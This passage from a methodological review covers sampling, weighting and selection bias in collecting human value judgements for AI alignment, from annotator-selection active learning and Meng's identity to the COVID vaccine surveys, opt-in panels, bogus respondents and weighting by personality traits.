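In *Annotator-Centric Active Learning for Subjective NLP Tasks* (2024), van der Meer, Falk and colleagues tested a version of active learning with an added step that selects which annotator should label each text. Ordinary active learning obtains labels for the texts from which a model is likely to learn most, and assumes that each text has one correct label. One strategy for selecting annotators chose the person who had most often given the rarest label so far. Another chose the person for whom the texts they had already labeled were least like the new one, and a third chose the person whose record differed most from everyone else's.

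They ran the loop on three existing collections of labels and trained a small language model to predict how annotators would divide on each text. The clearest results came from DICES, in which 172 people judged whether chatbot replies in 990 conversations were safe. Each conversation received an average of 73 judgements. The table shows results when the loop picked the conversations at random. The last two columns measure the mismatch between predicted and actual answers, so lower is better.

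| Who labelled each conversation | Labels saved | Mismatch with the overall split | Mismatch for the worst-served 10% of annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| All annotators | 0.1% | 0.112 | 0.425 |
| One chosen at random | 36.8% | 0.100 | 0.453 |
| One who often gave the rarest label | 32.7% | 0.101 | 0.450 |
| One who had labelled different texts | 35.5% | 0.103 | 0.447 |
| One with the most unusual record | 30.0% | 0.142 | 0.370 |

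Van der Meer and colleagues report that their approach can reduce the number of labels needed by up to about 40%. Choosing annotators at random saved almost as many labels as the best strategy, so most of the saving came from asking one person at a time instead of all of them. Targeted selection had more effect on whose views the model learned. Seeking out annotators with unusual records gave the best predictions for the people whose views the model otherwise predicted worst, but the worst predictions of the overall split of opinion.

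That strategy also exaggerated disagreement. Near the end of the process, only 17% of the conversations had labels about as divided as those of the full group, compared with 64% under random selection. Weighting labels by the inverse of each annotator's recorded chance of selection would correct this distortion, but the targeted strategies always pick the top-ranked annotator, so there are no usable selection probabilities to record.

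The benefits were smaller on the other two collections, which had only three or four labels per text and so offered little choice of annotator. On tweets labelled for moral content, choosing annotators saved no more labels than ordinary active learning. On social media comments rated for hate speech, both methods saved about 60%. All of these tests were simulations using existing labels, so nobody had to find the chosen annotators or persuade them to take part.

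Later work has not settled whether such methods help to represent a population. *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation* (2025) offers a framework for choosing texts and annotators, and argues that researchers need to separate differences of opinion from mistakes. This matters because other methods choose annotators for their accuracy. In *Improving Annotator Selection in Active Learning Using a Mood and Fatigue-Aware Recommender*, Mortágua (2025) reduced labelling errors by ranking simulated annotators on past accuracy, mood and tiredness. On a question about values, ranking annotators by agreement with the majority would exclude dissenters.

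### Answers that differ

Recruiting people with different values achieves little if all the answers they can choose from express the same values. Zhang and colleagues investigated this in a separate survey, in which YouGov recruited 3,000 people in each of the five countries. The samples matched the national populations by age, gender, education and region, and also by race in the United States. This survey therefore came closer to representing the public than the Community Alignment dataset did.

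Each participant saw 20 of 60 everyday chatbot requests, such as for travel recommendations or help with writing, and chose between four answers for each. The researchers had selected three of the answers by hand, two expressing opposing values and one balanced. The fourth was the default answer from Llama 3.3, a Meta language model.

For 70% of the requests, the answers differed along one of two dimensions that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel identified in the World Values Survey. One contrasts traditional and religious beliefs with secular-rational ones. The other contrasts survival values, which emphasise economic and physical security, with self-expression, which emphasises individual autonomy. In every country, participants' average choices clustered around the balanced answers, but a substantial share fell into each of the four combinations of values.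 The countries differed little.

The researchers then gave the same requests to 21 language models. Almost all of the models' answers in English were secular-rational and favoured self-expression, which matched the preferences of only 41% of the participants.

This limits what developers can learn from people's choices. Developers typically generate several answers to a request independently and ask people to pick one. When Zhang and colleagues generated sets of four answers this way, an average of 15% of the sets contained at least one answer with traditional values, and 30% contained one with survival values. When they instead asked a model to write four answers together that "represent diverse values", without saying which values, the shares rose to 60% for traditional values and 53% for survival values. OpenAI's GPT-4o classified the answers, and its labels matched the researchers' on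 80–91% of the answers they had labelled themselves.

Suppose a grieving participant would like an answer that draws on their faith, but all four answers on offer are secular. The participant has to choose for some other reason, perhaps length or tone, so the dataset doesn't record their preference for a religious answer. Neither giving that choice a larger weight nor recruiting more religious people would recover it.

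Zhang and colleagues also tried to train a version of Llama to favour traditional values, using the requests from PRISM and having GPT-4o choose the preferred answers. When the training used PRISM's original answers, which came from 21 models, GPT-4o judged the trained model more traditional than the untrained one in 53% of comparisons, hardly better than chance. When it used answers that a single model had written together to be diverse, the trained model was judged more traditional in 82%. Community Alignment uses such answers throughout, except that one of the four in the opening turn is the model's default. Even with this method, about 40% of the sets in the earlier test had no traditional answer.

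### A hundred people per country

Agarwal and colleagues released the PLURAL dataset in July 2026. It pairs each invented dilemma with two contrasting replies, so the answers differ by design. They selected 100 people from each of 20 countries in the Integrated Values Survey, because processing every respondent would have required millions of calls to language models. They did not recruit anyone, since these people had already taken the survey.

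To choose the strata, the researchers calculated how much of the variation in answers to the value questions each demographic variable explained. They weighed this against how many strata the variable would create and how many people were missing data for it. They chose sex, four age bands and three levels of education, which make 2 × 4 × 3 = 24 strata. This combination explained substantially more of the variation than sex and age alone.

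They set the sample size by simulation. For each of the survey's 92 countries, they drew 10,000 proportionate stratified samples at each of a range of sizes from 50 to 500 people. They compared every sample with the country's weighted demographic make-up using total variation distance, the share of people who would have to move to a different stratum for the two to match exactly. They wanted this distance to be below 5% in 99% of samples. That took between 50 and 100 people, depending on the country, so they used 100 for every country.

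This procedure gives the sample the right proportions of, say, older women with little schooling, but a sample of 100 people still gives an imprecise picture of a country's values. When half of a population agrees with a statement, the standard error in a simple random sample of 100 is √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 100), or 5 percentage points, so the 95% margin of error is about ±10 points. Two countries with samples of this size would have to differ by about 14 points for the difference to be statistically significant. With 1,200 people, a typical size for the original national surveys, the standard error is 1.4 points.

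Stratifying helps only as far as the strata predict the answers. In the invented example, where graduates and non-graduates are 30 points apart, stratifying a sample of 100 proportionately reduces the standard error from 4.9 to 4.7 points. Generating more material from the same people does not help. PLURAL's design calls for 205 dilemmas per person, but they all reflect the views of the same 100 people.

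A hundred people can be enough for a task that combines many questions. Agarwal and colleagues trained a simple classifier to guess which of five countries a respondent came from. It was right 89% of the time from the original survey answers and 78% from the generated replies, compared with 20% by chance. Small differences across many questions can together identify a country, even when the percentage for each question is imprecise.

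PLURAL has the same number of people from each country, which is a form of disproportionate sampling. This suits comparisons between countries, but it gives Iceland as many people as India, which has more than 3,000 times its population. Describing the 20 countries as a whole would require weighting by population, and the result would depend heavily on 100 Indians and 100 Chinese people. Within a country, the 24 strata average about four people each. If opinion in a stratum is evenly split, the standard error with four people is 25 percentage points.

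## When those who answer differ from others like them

Weighting and targeted recruitment both assume that the people who answer resemble the rest of their stratum. In the invented example, 70% of the non-graduates who volunteered agreed that children should learn obedience before independence. Suppose that 80% of all non-graduates in the town would agree, and that the graduates who volunteered are typical of the town's graduates. The true figure for the town is then 0.3 × 40% + 0.7 × 80% = 68%, but the weighted estimate is still 61%.

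Of the town's 70,000 non-graduates, 56,000 would agree and 14,000 would not. The website attracted 280 of those who would agree (0.5%) and 120 of those who would not (0.86%). This is selection on the answer, meaning that taking part depends on the value being measured, even among people in the same stratum. The link can be indirect. For example, people who value independence may be more willing to try an unfamiliar website, or a personality trait may influence both people's values and whether they take part. Weighting by education can't correct for this selection.

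Recruiting ten times as many volunteers from the same website would shrink the margin of error from ±3.4 points to ±1.1, but the estimate would still be 7 points too low.

### Meng's identity

The statistician Xiao-Li Meng worked out what determines the size of such errors. For any sample, as Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, shows, the gap between the respondents' average and the population's average is

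error = ρ × √((1 − f) ÷ f) × σ

where f is the fraction of the population that answered and σ is the standard deviation of the answers across the whole population. The remaining term, ρ, is the correlation between answering and the answer. To define it, let R be 1 for everyone who answers and 0 for everyone who doesn't, and let G be the answer each person gives or would give. Then ρ is the correlation of R and G over the entire population.

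The proof takes a few lines. The respondents' average is the population average of R × G divided by the population average of R, which is f. Subtracting the population average of G gives

error = (average of R × G − f × average of G) ÷ f

The part in brackets is the covariance of R and G, which equals ρ times the standard deviation of R times σ. Since R is 1 for a fraction f of people, its standard deviation is √(f(1 − f)). Dividing by f gives the identity above. The identity follows from algebra, so it assumes only that the recorded answers are true and nothing about how people came to answer.

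If 250,000 people answer a survey in a country of 250 million, f is 0.001 and √((1 − f) ÷ f) is 31.6. With a correlation of 0.005 and a spread of 0.5, the error is 0.005 × 31.6 × 0.5 = 0.079, or about 8 percentage points. A simple random sample of 40 people has a typical error of 0.5 ÷ √40, which is also 0.079. Yet the usual formula would give the large survey a margin of error of ±0.2 points.

Even a correlation of 0.005 reflects a considerable difference in behaviour. If the country is evenly split, 1.16 in every 1,000 people who agree answer the survey, compared with 0.84 in every 1,000 who don't agree, so those who agree are about 1.4 times as likely to respond. Meng estimated a correlation of about −0.005 for people reporting in a large US survey that they would vote for Donald Trump in 2016. With that correlation, answers from 1% of eligible voters, about 2.3 million people, would be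 as accurate as a random sample of about 400.

In a simple random sample, chance alone makes ρ differ from zero by about 1 ÷ √(N − 1), where N is the size of the population. For 250 million people, that is 0.00006. This figure shrinks as the population grows, which cancels the effect of a smaller f, so a random sample of 1,000 works about as well for a country as for a town. This no longer holds when people's answers affect whether they respond, because that effect doesn't weaken as the population grows.

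Collecting more answers may not reduce the error, because raising f lowers √((1 − f) ÷ f) but usually changes ρ too. If the survey collects a million answers and those who agree are still 1.4 times as likely to respond, ρ doubles to 0.01 and the error stays at 8 points. Size helps once a dataset covers most of the population. Meng compares records covering 80% of a population with a survey that contacts 1% of it and gets replies from 60% of those contacted. If ρ were the same in both, the error in the records would be about 26 times smaller.

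For a weighted estimate, the relevant correlation is between people's answers and their weights, with everyone who didn't answer given a weight of zero. Kish's effective sample size replaces the number of respondents. In the invented town, weighting by education reduces the correlation from −0.034 to −0.013 and the error from 16 points to 7. The weighted survey is still only as accurate as a random sample of about 42 people, although its effective sample size by Kish's formula is 727.

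Researchers cannot calculate ρ from the survey alone, because it includes only people who answered. They need another source for the true population figure, which they rarely have for values. The best evidence about selection on the answer therefore comes from questions of fact.

### The vaccine surveys

In early 2021, researchers could check very large surveys against official counts of COVID-19 vaccinations. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared three online surveys with Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) figures for the share of American adults who had received a first dose.

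| | Delphi-Facebook | Census Household Pulse | Axios-Ipsos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | About 250,000 a week | About 75,000 per wave | About 1,000 per wave |
| Source | Active Facebook users | Addresses for which the Census Bureau had an email or mobile number | Panel recruited by post from random addresses, with tablets for people offline |
| Main weighting variables | Age, gender, state | Age, sex, state, education, race, household size | Age, gender, race, education, region, income, party |
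| Overestimate in mid-May 2021 | 17 points | 14 points | 4 points |

In April 2021, the Facebook survey was about as accurate as a random sample of fewer than ten people.

Part of the Facebook survey's error came from having the wrong mix of people. Adults with no more than a high school education make up 39% of the population and were less likely to be vaccinated, but they had only 21% of the weight in the survey, which did not weight by education. The Household Pulse did weight by education, which raised this group's share from 14% to the correct 39%, yet it still overestimated vaccination by more than ten points. Its respondents therefore differed from other Americans in ways its weights did not capture. Bradley and colleagues suspect that political affiliation and rural residence played a part, and vaccinated people may have been keener to answer questions about the pandemic.

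They also checked whether better weights explained why the smallest survey was more accurate. When they reweighted one of its March waves by age and gender alone, its error rose by one point, to a 2-point overestimate, while the Facebook survey was 11 points too high in the same period. Most of the difference in accuracy therefore came from how the surveys found their respondents. A small sample doesn't guarantee quality, though, since two of three other small or medium-sized online surveys they examined also missed the benchmark.

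A reply, *Big data, big problems* (2021), objects that the correlation in Meng's identity is a limited guide to a survey's quality. When researchers calculate it from the total error, it includes errors unrelated to who answered, and no single number can show whether a survey suits every purpose, such as tracking trends. The first point is right. Bradley and colleagues acknowledge that their measure includes the effects of question wording, so nobody can tell how much of the 17 points came from people wrongly reporting a vaccination. But the big surveys got the trend wrong too, exaggerating how fast vaccination was rising as their errors grew from a few points in January to double digits in May.

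The error could have grown without any change in who was answering. Early in 2021, eligibility largely determined who could be vaccinated. If people willing to be vaccinated were always more likely to answer surveys, the error could have grown once vaccination became a matter of choice.

Surveys elsewhere had similar problems. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* found that in India the same Facebook programme, with a median of 25,000 respondents, overestimated vaccination by 37 points on average. A smaller designed survey, with a median of 2,700, was 14 points too high. In Germany, *Evaluating the accuracy of survey data* compared 34 surveys with official figures for people aged 18 to 59 and found a median error of 9.8 points. Of the 29 surveys that differed significantly from the official figures, 24 were too high.

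### How much bias weighting removes from opt-in samples

Vaccination during a pandemic is an unusual subject, and people who refused the vaccine may have had particular reasons to avoid surveys about it. The Pew Research Center's tests cover a wider range of questions. In the 2018 study described earlier, Mercer and colleagues found that raking on demographic and political variables removed only about a quarter of the average error.

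Mercer and colleagues repeated every calculation on 1,000 random subsamples and tried two other methods besides raking. Matching keeps the volunteers who most resemble the people in a representative file. Propensity weighting models how likely someone with given characteristics is to be in the volunteer sample, and gives more weight to the kinds of people who seldom volunteer. The researchers tested the three methods alone and in combination, and the best of these removed about 30% of the bias. Under raking, samples of 8,000 had an average margin of error of ±0.5 points, compared with ±1.8 for samples of 2,000, but they were no less biased.

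In a later Pew study, *Comparing Two Types of Online Survey Samples*, Mercer and Lau (2023) compared opt-in samples with probability-based panels, whose organisers recruit members from randomly drawn addresses. In the summer of 2021, they gave the same questionnaire to three samples of each kind, with about 5,000 Americans in each, and checked 28 results against government data. All the samples were weighted identically, using 12 variables that included volunteering, voter registration, religion and frequency of internet use, according to slides from the Pew Research Center. After weighting, the average error was still 5.8 points in the opt-in samples, compared with 2.6 in the probability panels.

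In probability panels, too, whether people take part is related to how they would answer. All three panels overestimated turnout in the 2020 election by 8 or 9 points, even though their weights adjusted for volunteering and voter registration. Two of the three opt-in samples came within a point of the true figure. Mercer and Lau attribute the panels' error to having too many politically and civically engaged people. Even a carefully weighted poll includes only people who are willing to respond to a pollster (Undark, 2024).

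Enns and Marshall (2026), in *Probability-Based Samples Can No Longer Serve as the Heuristic*, argue that the label "probability-based" inspires too much confidence because it no longer guarantees an accurate survey. They work for a firm that conducts both probability and nonprobability surveys. The turnout figures support their warning, but the probability panels in Pew's comparison were still twice as accurate on average.

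### False respondents

Some of the error in opt-in samples comes from people who barely read the questions. Mercer and Lau asked everyone 16 yes/no questions. In the opt-in samples, 8% answered yes to at least ten of them, compared with 1–2% in the probability panels. Similarly large shares of the opt-in samples claimed to have received at least three of four government benefits, such as Social Security and unemployment compensation, though almost nobody in the country has. Mercer and Lau call these people "bogus respondents" and think they account for much of the error.

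Respondents who said yes to at least ten questions were most common in groups that are hard to reach with surveys. In the opt-in samples, they made up 15% of adults under 30 and 19% of Hispanic adults. The opt-in estimates for these groups were off by about 11 points on average, compared with 6.4 for all adults on the same questions. In the probability panels, the average error for both groups was 3.6 points.

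False answers distort survey results most when few people hold a view. If 2% of a group believe something outrageous and 15% of its apparent members say yes to everything, the survey will show about 17% agreement. Something like this may have happened in December 2023, when The Economist published an opt-in poll showing a striking amount of Holocaust denial among young Americans. Good Authority reports that a Pew survey using a probability sample later found a different pattern.

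Weighting can magnify the problem. Suppose a sample of 1,000 contains 50 false respondents, ten claiming to belong to each of five ethnic groups. One of these groups makes up 10% of the population, but only 20 genuine members took part, so with the ten false ones it makes up 3% of the sample. Post-stratification gives each of these 30 respondents a weight of 10% ÷ 3%, or 3.3, which raises the false respondents' share of the total weight from 1% to 3.3%. If all ten say yes to a question on which 10% of the genuine members would, the survey's estimate for the group will be 40%.

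This can happen with any characteristic that respondents report about themselves. In the Prolific sample of 500 discussed earlier, people who had never used a chatbot would need weights of at least 13. If ten chatbot users ticked "never" by mistake, they would hold over a quarter of the total weight. The Pew Research Center warns in its slides that a sizeable share of the respondents in some groups may not belong there, but statistical models treat all self-descriptions as correct. Quotas worsen the problem when they give people a reason to lie. Once the places for common groups are full, only people who claim to belong to a scarce group can earn the fee.

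Researchers can remove people who contradict themselves, answer impossibly fast or say yes to everything, but these checks work less well against AI systems that fill in surveys. In 2025 the political scientist Sean Westwood tested a program built on a language model, which answered as an invented person and kept track of its earlier replies. It passed 99.8% of standard attention checks, which researchers include to catch careless people. Data contaminated in this way could look cleaner than data from tired people, while recording what a language model produces for a given age and ethnicity. Recruiting by post to random addresses makes it harder for one operator to enter hundreds of times, though a genuine panel member can still have a chatbot answer the questionnaire.

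False respondents also break the condition on which Meng's identity depends, that the recorded answers are true. Finding more people or modelling who takes part won't correct their answers, so researchers need to remove them first. (Real people can also answer dishonestly, which is a separate problem of measurement.)

### Bounds and models of who answers

Even if every answer is genuine, the data can't show how strong the selection was, because each row of this table would have produced the same 280 non-graduates who agreed and 120 who disagreed.

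| Invented example: share of all non-graduates who agree | Chance of volunteering for those who agree | Chance of volunteering for those who don't |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.80% | 0.34% |
| 70% | 0.57% | 0.57% |
| 80% | 0.50% | 0.86% |
| 90% | 0.44% | 1.71% |

Ordinary weighting assumes the second row. Researchers who don't want to assume anything can calculate bounds, a method associated with the economist Charles Manski. They first suppose that everyone who didn't answer would disagree, then that they all would agree. With 1,000 volunteers from a town of 100,000, half of whom agree, the true figure could lie anywhere from 0.5% to 99.5%. The width of this range equals the share of people whose answers are missing. If 90% of a random sample replies, the range is 10 points wide, apart from sampling error, and that may be narrow enough to be useful.

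Researchers can narrow the range by assuming a limit on how much participation could depend on the answer. Suppose they are confident that, within each stratum, people who disagree are between half and twice as likely to volunteer as people who agree. The true share is then between 54% and 82% for non-graduates and between 25% and 57% for graduates. For the whole town, the range is 45% to 75%, which contains the true 68%. This range is only as trustworthy as the assumed limits, but readers can see and dispute them.

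Proxy pattern-mixture models apply the same idea with more information. Researchers predict people's answers from characteristics known for the whole population, then check how the estimate changes as they assume participation depends less on the predicted answer and more on the real one. *Using Proxy Pattern-Mixture Models to Explain Bias* (2023) applies this method to the two large vaccine surveys.

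A selection model produces a single corrected estimate. The best known, published by the economist James Heckman in 1979, has one equation for whether people take part and another for what they answer, and allows unmeasured causes to affect both. It works best with a variable that affects participation but not opinions. For example, researchers might randomly offer some people £5 and others £20. If the non-graduates brought in by the larger payment are more likely to value obedience than those who would accept £5, the model can extrapolate to those who would refuse even £20. Without such a variable, the correction depends on assumptions about the shape of statistical distributions, which researchers usually can't check.

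A recent test on ratings of AI answers shows how much depends on the assumptions. Chatbot users can often click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, but few do, and dissatisfied users may be more likely to. In *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, Morandi and Viswanathan (2026) simulated this with a public dataset of about 10,000 chatbot answers on 18 topics. They counted an answer as good if GPT-4 had given it at least 7 out of 10, and 62.5% of the answers qualified. In the main simulation, dissatisfied users were up to ten times as likely as satisfied ones to leave a rating.

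The raw ratings put the share of good answers at 26%. Weighting by topic raised this only to 38%, because complaints were overrepresented within each topic. For each topic, the researchers had only the number of total ratings and the number of positive ratings, which weren't enough to determine three unknowns: the share of good answers and the response rates of satisfied and dissatisfied users. More elaborate models that made only weak assumptions about the response rates were off by 22 to 33 points.

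The most successful model assumed that satisfied users rate roughly 7% of answers and that dissatisfied users are about 2.5 times as likely to respond, with wide leeway around both figures. It estimated that 55% of answers were good, with an interval from 38% to 72%. The interval contained the true figure in all 50 repetitions of the simulation. But the model started with unusually good information, because the simulator drew satisfied users' response rates from a range of 2% to 12%, which averages exactly 7%. When the researchers removed the excess of complaints, the same model was off by 12.5 points, while the raw ratings were off by only 2.5.

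Companies with real feedback could estimate the response rates from their counts of thumbs-up and thumbs-down, but they would have to guess what share of answers is good, which is what they want to find out. Morandi and Viswanathan reply that a rough guess is enough because their assumptions are loose. They also advise companies to vary the assumptions and, if the estimate changes dramatically, to conclude that the data contain too little information.

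### Follow-up and reference samples

Collecting better data is more expensive, but it replaces some of these assumptions with evidence. If researchers know whom they invited, they can follow up people who didn't reply. Suppose they invite 1,000 randomly chosen non-graduates, 400 respond and 70% of those agree with a statement. The researchers then pick 60 of the other 600 at random and pursue them with letters, home visits and larger payments. If 52 of the 60 agree with the statement, the estimate for non-graduates becomes 0.4 × 70% + 0.6 × 87%, or 80%. Morris Hansen and William Hurwitz published this approach in 1946. It assumes that nearly everyone in the follow-up answers and that the pressure doesn't change what they say. A website that recruits volunteers has no list of people who ignored it, so it can't use this method.

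The volunteers' figure can instead be compared with one from a small probability sample. Suppose the researchers draw 100 non-graduates at random from the town's register and all of them reply. Their figure will be close to 80%, with a standard error of 4 points. Combining it with the graduates' 40% gives an estimate for the town with a typical error of 2.9 points, compared with 7.2 for the original weighted estimate. If the researchers average the two figures for non-graduates, the one from the 400 volunteers should get only about 13% of the weight, because it is typically off by more than 10 points. This fits Meng's conclusion that small, high-quality samples should count for far more than their size suggests.

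Researchers can also use a trusted figure for one question to adjust the answers to others. Bradley and colleagues report that, since June 2021, the AP-NORC survey panel has weighted its COVID-19 surveys to match the CDC's count of vaccinated people. This makes the vaccination estimate right by design. It also improves the estimates for other questions, such as trust in doctors, if the surplus of vaccinated respondents distorted them. Researchers could weight a values dataset in the same way, using a benchmark from a probability survey that asked one of the same questions.

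All of this depends on the reference sample being better than the one it corrects. If half of the 100 non-graduates refused, and those who prized independence were more willing to reply, the reference figure would be biased too. For voter turnout, correcting opt-in samples with one of the probability panels from 2021 would have added 8 or 9 points of error to estimates that were nearly right.

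## Personality as a weighting variable

Weighting the invented town by education left the estimate at 61%, 7 points below the true 68%, because the non-graduates who volunteered valued obedience less than other non-graduates did. Researchers could close part of that gap if they knew what else set the volunteers apart. Personality is an obvious candidate, since it could affect both whether people answer a survey and what they think children should learn.

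### Traits and types

Most personality researchers describe people by five traits, the Big Five. Openness to experience is curiosity and a taste for new ideas, conscientiousness is self-discipline and reliability, extraversion is sociability and energy, and agreeableness is warmth and cooperation. People high in the fifth trait, emotional stability, rarely become anxious or upset. The shortest questionnaires have two items per trait. In the ten-item test that Valentino and Pearson describe in *Online survey respondents reveal different personality traits compared to face-to-face respondents*, the openness items ask people to rate how well "open to new experiences, complex" and "conventional, uncreative" fit them, and the second rating counts in reverse.

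Popular personality tests sort people into types, such as introverts and extraverts. But most people score near the middle of a trait, so a cut there separates people who barely differ. Suppose scores follow a bell curve and people's scores on two occasions correlate at 0.8, which is respectable for a questionnaire. About 20% of people would then land on the other side of the midpoint the second time. If a type combined four unrelated scales like this, about 60% of people would change type. With trait scores, researchers can divide people into several bands, or adjust the weights until the sample's average score matches the population's.

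### Personality and taking part

The American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey, interviewed one sample at home and another online in both 2012 and 2016. *Assessing the Implications of a Mode Change* (Hillygus, Valentino and colleagues, 2017) compared the two samples. In 2012 the online respondents came from a standing panel and had already completed an average of 324 surveys each. The people interviewed at home were substantially more open to experience. Even after weighting matched both samples to the same demographic benchmarks, the online sample was more conservative on immigration, the environment and social spending.

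In 2016 the organisers recruited a new online sample, mostly from postal addresses. The differences in openness and politics both shrank greatly. Hillygus and colleagues suspect that people willing to answer hundreds of surveys alone at a screen differ from those who will let a stranger in for a 90-minute interview. Valentino, Zhirkov and colleagues (2020) later analysed the same two elections in *The consequences of personality biases in online panels for measuring public opinion* and found that people who had completed more surveys were less open.

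In the invented town, the sample will instead have too few people of low openness. Either shortage can occur, depending on where the respondents come from. In *Personality biases in different types of internet samples can influence research outcomes*, Buchanan found that people who volunteered for an online personality test were more open than members of a paid research panel. A correction designed for one source of respondents could therefore make a sample from another source less representative.

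Personality traits also predict who keeps answering surveys. In *Personality as a Predictor of Unit Nonresponse in Panel Data*, Cheng, Zamarro and Orriens (2016) tried to infer personality in an internet panel from paradata, the records of how people fill in a survey. These proxies predicted dropping out much as self-reported traits did. But the researchers couldn't tell whether the proxies captured personality or something else about people's lives, and concluded that panels need proper trait measures or better proxies.

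In *The Psychological and Personality-Based Underpinnings of Survey Nonresponse*, Dutwin, Yan and colleagues (2025) gave 20 psychological scales to 5,818 members of an American probability panel and compared the scores with how often each person had answered surveys over the previous six months. Fourteen scales, including openness, predicted participation. After the researchers controlled for age, sex, race, education and region, only eight did, and openness was not one of them. This suggests that demographic weighting would correct for most of the effect of openness on participation in that panel.

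The strongest predictors of participation were outside the Big Five. Participation fell by 15% for each point on the narcissism scale even with demographic controls, though that scale was one of the two least reliable. People sympathetic to authoritarianism also took part less, while participation rose by about 2% for each point of conscientiousness. Everyone in the study had joined the panel and stayed long enough to take the test, and the cumulative response rate was only 9%, so the results can't show how people who never joined would have scored.

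Other studies disagree about the size and even the direction of these effects. A conference paper, *Panel attrition in the BHPS* (2009), reports that conscientious people were less willing to take part in a German survey. Richter, Körtner and Saßenroth (2014) state their conclusion in their title, *Personality Has Minor Effects on Panel Attrition*. Schaurer and Weiß, however, found a notable personality bias among respondents to a German online survey about COVID-19. Personality may affect whether people join a survey more than whether they stay in it, which would reconcile these results.

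### Personality and values

Traits describe what people tend to do, and values describe what they think is important. A person can prize creativity without being creative. *Personality Traits and Personal Values* (Parks-Leduc, Feldman and Bardi, 2015) combined 60 studies that measured the Big Five alongside ten values defined by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. The table lists the 18 of 50 correlations that held up across studies.

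| Trait | Correlation with values |
|---|---|
| Openness to experience | Self-direction 0.52, stimulation 0.36, universalism 0.33, tradition −0.31, conformity −0.27, security −0.24 |
| Agreeableness | Benevolence 0.61, power −0.42, universalism 0.39, conformity 0.26, tradition 0.22 |
| Extraversion | Stimulation 0.36, power 0.31, achievement 0.31, hedonism 0.20 |
| Conscientiousness | Security 0.37, conformity 0.27, achievement 0.17 |
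| Emotional stability | None |

Self-direction means valuing independent thought and action, and conformity means valuing other people's expectations, so a question that sets obedience against independence involves both values. Openness correlates with them in opposite directions. If three-quarters of a population agree with a statement, a correlation of 0.27 with openness implies that agreement rates in the more open and less open halves differ by about 14 percentage points. A correlation of 0.52 implies a difference of 27 points.

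These figures overstate how useful personality is as a weighting variable, because Parks-Leduc and colleagues corrected them for the unreliability of the questionnaires, whereas researchers have to weight by uncorrected scores. Before correction, the strongest of the 50 correlations was 0.45, so the trait explained about 20% of the variation in the value. Some of the overlap may also come from wording. The predicted links were mostly stronger in studies that used a values questionnaire of short descriptions of people, probably because some of those descriptions resemble traits.

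The links between personality traits and values may also differ between countries, so a trait worth weighting by in one country may be useless in another. Parks-Leduc and colleagues found no consistent effect of culture, but most of the studies they combined came from fairly individualist countries. Fischer and Boer, in *Motivational Basis of Personality Traits*, combined data on 9,935 people in 14 countries and found that the links varied with threats such as scarce resources and restrictive institutions.

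The traits that affect survey participation don't all bias estimates of support for obedience in the same direction. Conscientious people answered more surveys in Dutwin and colleagues' panel, and they tend to value conformity, so overrepresenting them would raise the estimate. Underrepresenting authoritarians would lower it. Underrepresenting narcissists might raise it, since Hedrih (2026), in *Dark Triad traits are associated with self-enhancement and openness-to-change values*, reports on a meta-analysis that linked narcissism and two related traits to weaker conservative values. If these errors partly cancel, correcting for only one trait could make the estimate less accurate.

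### Weighting the example by openness

Suppose that people of low openness make up half of the town's non-graduates but only a quarter of the non-graduates who volunteered. Among these volunteers, 85% of those with low openness agree that obedience should come first, compared with 65% of the others, which gives the 70% found earlier. The researchers can now split the non-graduates into two groups by openness.

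| Invented example | Respondents | Sample share | Population share | Weight | Agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graduates | 600 | 60% | 30% | 0.5 | 40% |
| Non-graduates, low openness | 100 | 10% | 35% | 3.5 | 85% |
| Other non-graduates | 300 | 30% | 35% | 1.17 | 65% |

The weighted estimate is 0.3 × 40% + 0.35 × 85% + 0.35 × 65% = 64.5%, which closes half of the remaining gap to 68%. The other half persists because, even among equally open non-graduates, those who would agree are less likely to volunteer.

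Kish's formula puts the effective sample size at about 561, down from 727. As before, the formula overstates the loss of precision because the strata predict the answer. The margin of error narrows slightly, from ±3.4 points to ±3.3.

The gain depends heavily on how well the questionnaire measures openness. Suppose it misclassifies 20% of the people in each openness group. Half of the town's non-graduates would still test as low in openness, but the share of volunteers who do would rise from 25% to 35%, because some of the more open volunteers would be misclassified. The two openness groups would also look more alike, with 76% and 67% agreeing. Weighting by the test result would then raise the estimate only to 62.0%, so a fairly ordinary amount of error removes more than two-thirds of the improvement. This is a serious objection to using two items per trait, which is about all most surveys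 have room for.

Direct tests of weighting by personality against a known population figure are hard to find. The case for this weighting rests mainly on studies that examined participation and values separately.

### The missing benchmark

The example assumed that the researchers knew half of the town's non-graduates were low in openness. No census records personality, so they would have to take that figure from a survey. Several large surveys include the Big Five, and *Big Five Personality Dimensions in Large-Scale Surveys* (2023) reviews them. But these surveys only measure the personalities of people who respond.

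*Nonresponse at three stages in personality research*, a Danish study, drew a random pool of 100,175 adults and recruited 14,071 of them to a personality panel. Official records gave the age, sex, income, education and region of everyone in the pool. Five of the six traits measured were related to nonresponse in at least one stage. The records can show whether the 86% who didn't join were younger or poorer than those who did, but they contain no personality scores.

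The American election studies show how much the choice of benchmark can matter. In 2012 both samples were randomly selected, but they gave different estimates of how open Americans are. Valentino and Pearson say it is difficult to know which was more accurate, since personality may affect participation in both. Only 38% of the people selected for the home interviews took part, the lowest rate in the project's history. Good benchmarks are also expensive. The project estimated that in 2016 each home interview cost about $3,050 and each interview with a newly recruited online respondent about $400, before staff costs.

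An inexact benchmark can still be useful. If the true share of low-openness people among the town's non-graduates could be anywhere from 40% to 60%, the weighted estimate runs from 63.1% to 65.9%. Every value in that range is closer to 68% than the original 61% is. Using no benchmark amounts to assuming that the true share is 25%, the same as among the volunteers. The 40% to 60% range is also fairly generous, because a benchmark survey would find 40% when the truth is 50% only if the more open non-graduates were one and a half times as likely to reply as the less open ones.

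Researchers could also build a benchmark from the huge collections of volunteers' online personality scores, weighting them by age, sex and education. But if those three variables were enough to correct the scores, researchers would have much less reason to weight by personality.

### Comparing traits across countries

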